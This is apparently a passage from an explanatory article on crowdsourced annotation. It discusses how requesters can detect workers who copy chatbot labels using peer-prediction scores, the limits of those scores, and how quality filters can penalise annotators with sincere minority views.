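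For this to work, the requester's model has to resemble the one that workers copy. Suppose that the requester's model is plainly wrong about a quarter of the items it labels "yes". Honest workers answer "yes" 20% of the time on those items and 87% of the time on the rest, which gives the same 70% "yes" answers and 75% agreement as in the earlier example. A worker who copies a better model answers "no" on the mislabeled items and "yes" on the rest. This copier agrees with honest peers 85% of the time on the same item and 60% of the time on different items, and so scores 0.25, more than the 0.17 that honest workers get.

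Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of problem when they used one model's labels to check for copies of another's. The copied labels were often still clearly related to human answers. They suggest that requesters who don't know which chatbot workers use should calculate the score with several models and keep each worker's lowest result. This worked well in a test with two models. If every copier uses a different model, Dawid–Skene may be enough, because the copiers' answers are less likely to match.

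The same model can give different answers when asked twice. This mattered little for hateful comments. After the researchers controlled for a third set of GPT-4 labels, the remaining association between two other sets was 0.03, compared with 0.17 between two people's labels. For preferences, however, the association was 0.26 for GPT-4 and 0.23 for people. The researchers' guarantee that honest work earns the highest score requires the human figure to be higher, so it did not apply to preferences, although the method still had an AUC of 0.85 there.

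That guarantee also covers only simple cheating, such as copying every answer or a random selection of them. A worker could instead read each item and accept the chatbot's answer unless it is plainly wrong. In the example above, this worker would submit the same labels as someone who copied the better model, and also score 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues consider complicated mixtures of judgement and copying unrealistic, because the worker would still have to do much of the work. But people who consult a chatbot may mix the two without intending to deceive, as annotators who saw a model's suggestions seem to have done in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Such workers may well escape detection.

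The method is also unsuitable for factual tasks that models do well. If a model and all the honest workers identify every bird correctly, the workers agree completely within each group, whether or not they are looking at the same photograph. They therefore score zero, as copiers do. If models are better than people, any remaining agreement among workers may come from shared mistakes, and the method would reward it.

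In nearly all the tests, the requester needed a model's labels for only half the items to do better than ordinary peer prediction, and in some cases for only a fifth.

### Sincere but uncommon views

All these methods judge workers by how well their answers match or predict those of others, so people with uncommon views tend to get low scores. For example, an annotator might carefully judge the items that the model labels "yes" but have a different idea of what counts as offensive. If this annotator answers "yes" to half of them, in a pattern unrelated to other people's answers, peers will agree with the annotator 50% of the time, whether their answers are compared on the same item or on different items. The score is then zero, as it would be for copying or clicking at random. If the requester also bases pay on the score, the annotator could earn more by guessing what other people will say.

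In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well requesters can separate bad work from sincere disagreement. They used two datasets whose makers had already identified unreliable participants by other means. In the first, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them were unreliable. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork, and 40 were unreliable.

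The researchers ranked participants by average kappa and by two other methods, including MACE, which is related to Dawid–Skene, and then removed those with the lowest scores. For the second dataset, no method classified participants more accurately than removing nobody, which classified about 81% of them correctly. For the first, kappa and MACE helped a little, but only when the researchers removed fewer than 10% of participants. Removing more people eventually moved the average answers away from those of the reliable participants.

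Most unreliable participants' answers had about the same spread as everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than choose at random. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their labels. In these datasets, where 15% and 19% of participants were unreliable, that would leave most of the bad work. They did not test peer prediction, but its similarity to kappa suggests it could have the same difficulty.

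Some methods exclude workers who are likely to disagree before they answer. Liao and colleagues developed a system that predicts when a worker will disagree with the majority about an image and cancels the assignment. In simulations, it removed more than 35% of repeat judgements and preserved over 99.9% of majority labels. Needing fewer judgements is useful when workers are asked whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. But if they were asked whether a joke is offensive, a similar system could preserve the majority label while excluding many of the people who disagree with it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that disagreeing answers may contain useful information.

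Another approach, which *NUTMEG* (2025) describes, is a statistical model that allows different groups to have different correct answers. The model recovered the answers of both a majority and a minority with a quarter as much data, and its estimates of workers' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values. The estimates were about as good for minority workers as for the majority. But some items may have too few minority annotators to tell a shared view from careless work, and collecting more of their labels costs money that the requester may have hoped to save by not checking answers by hand.
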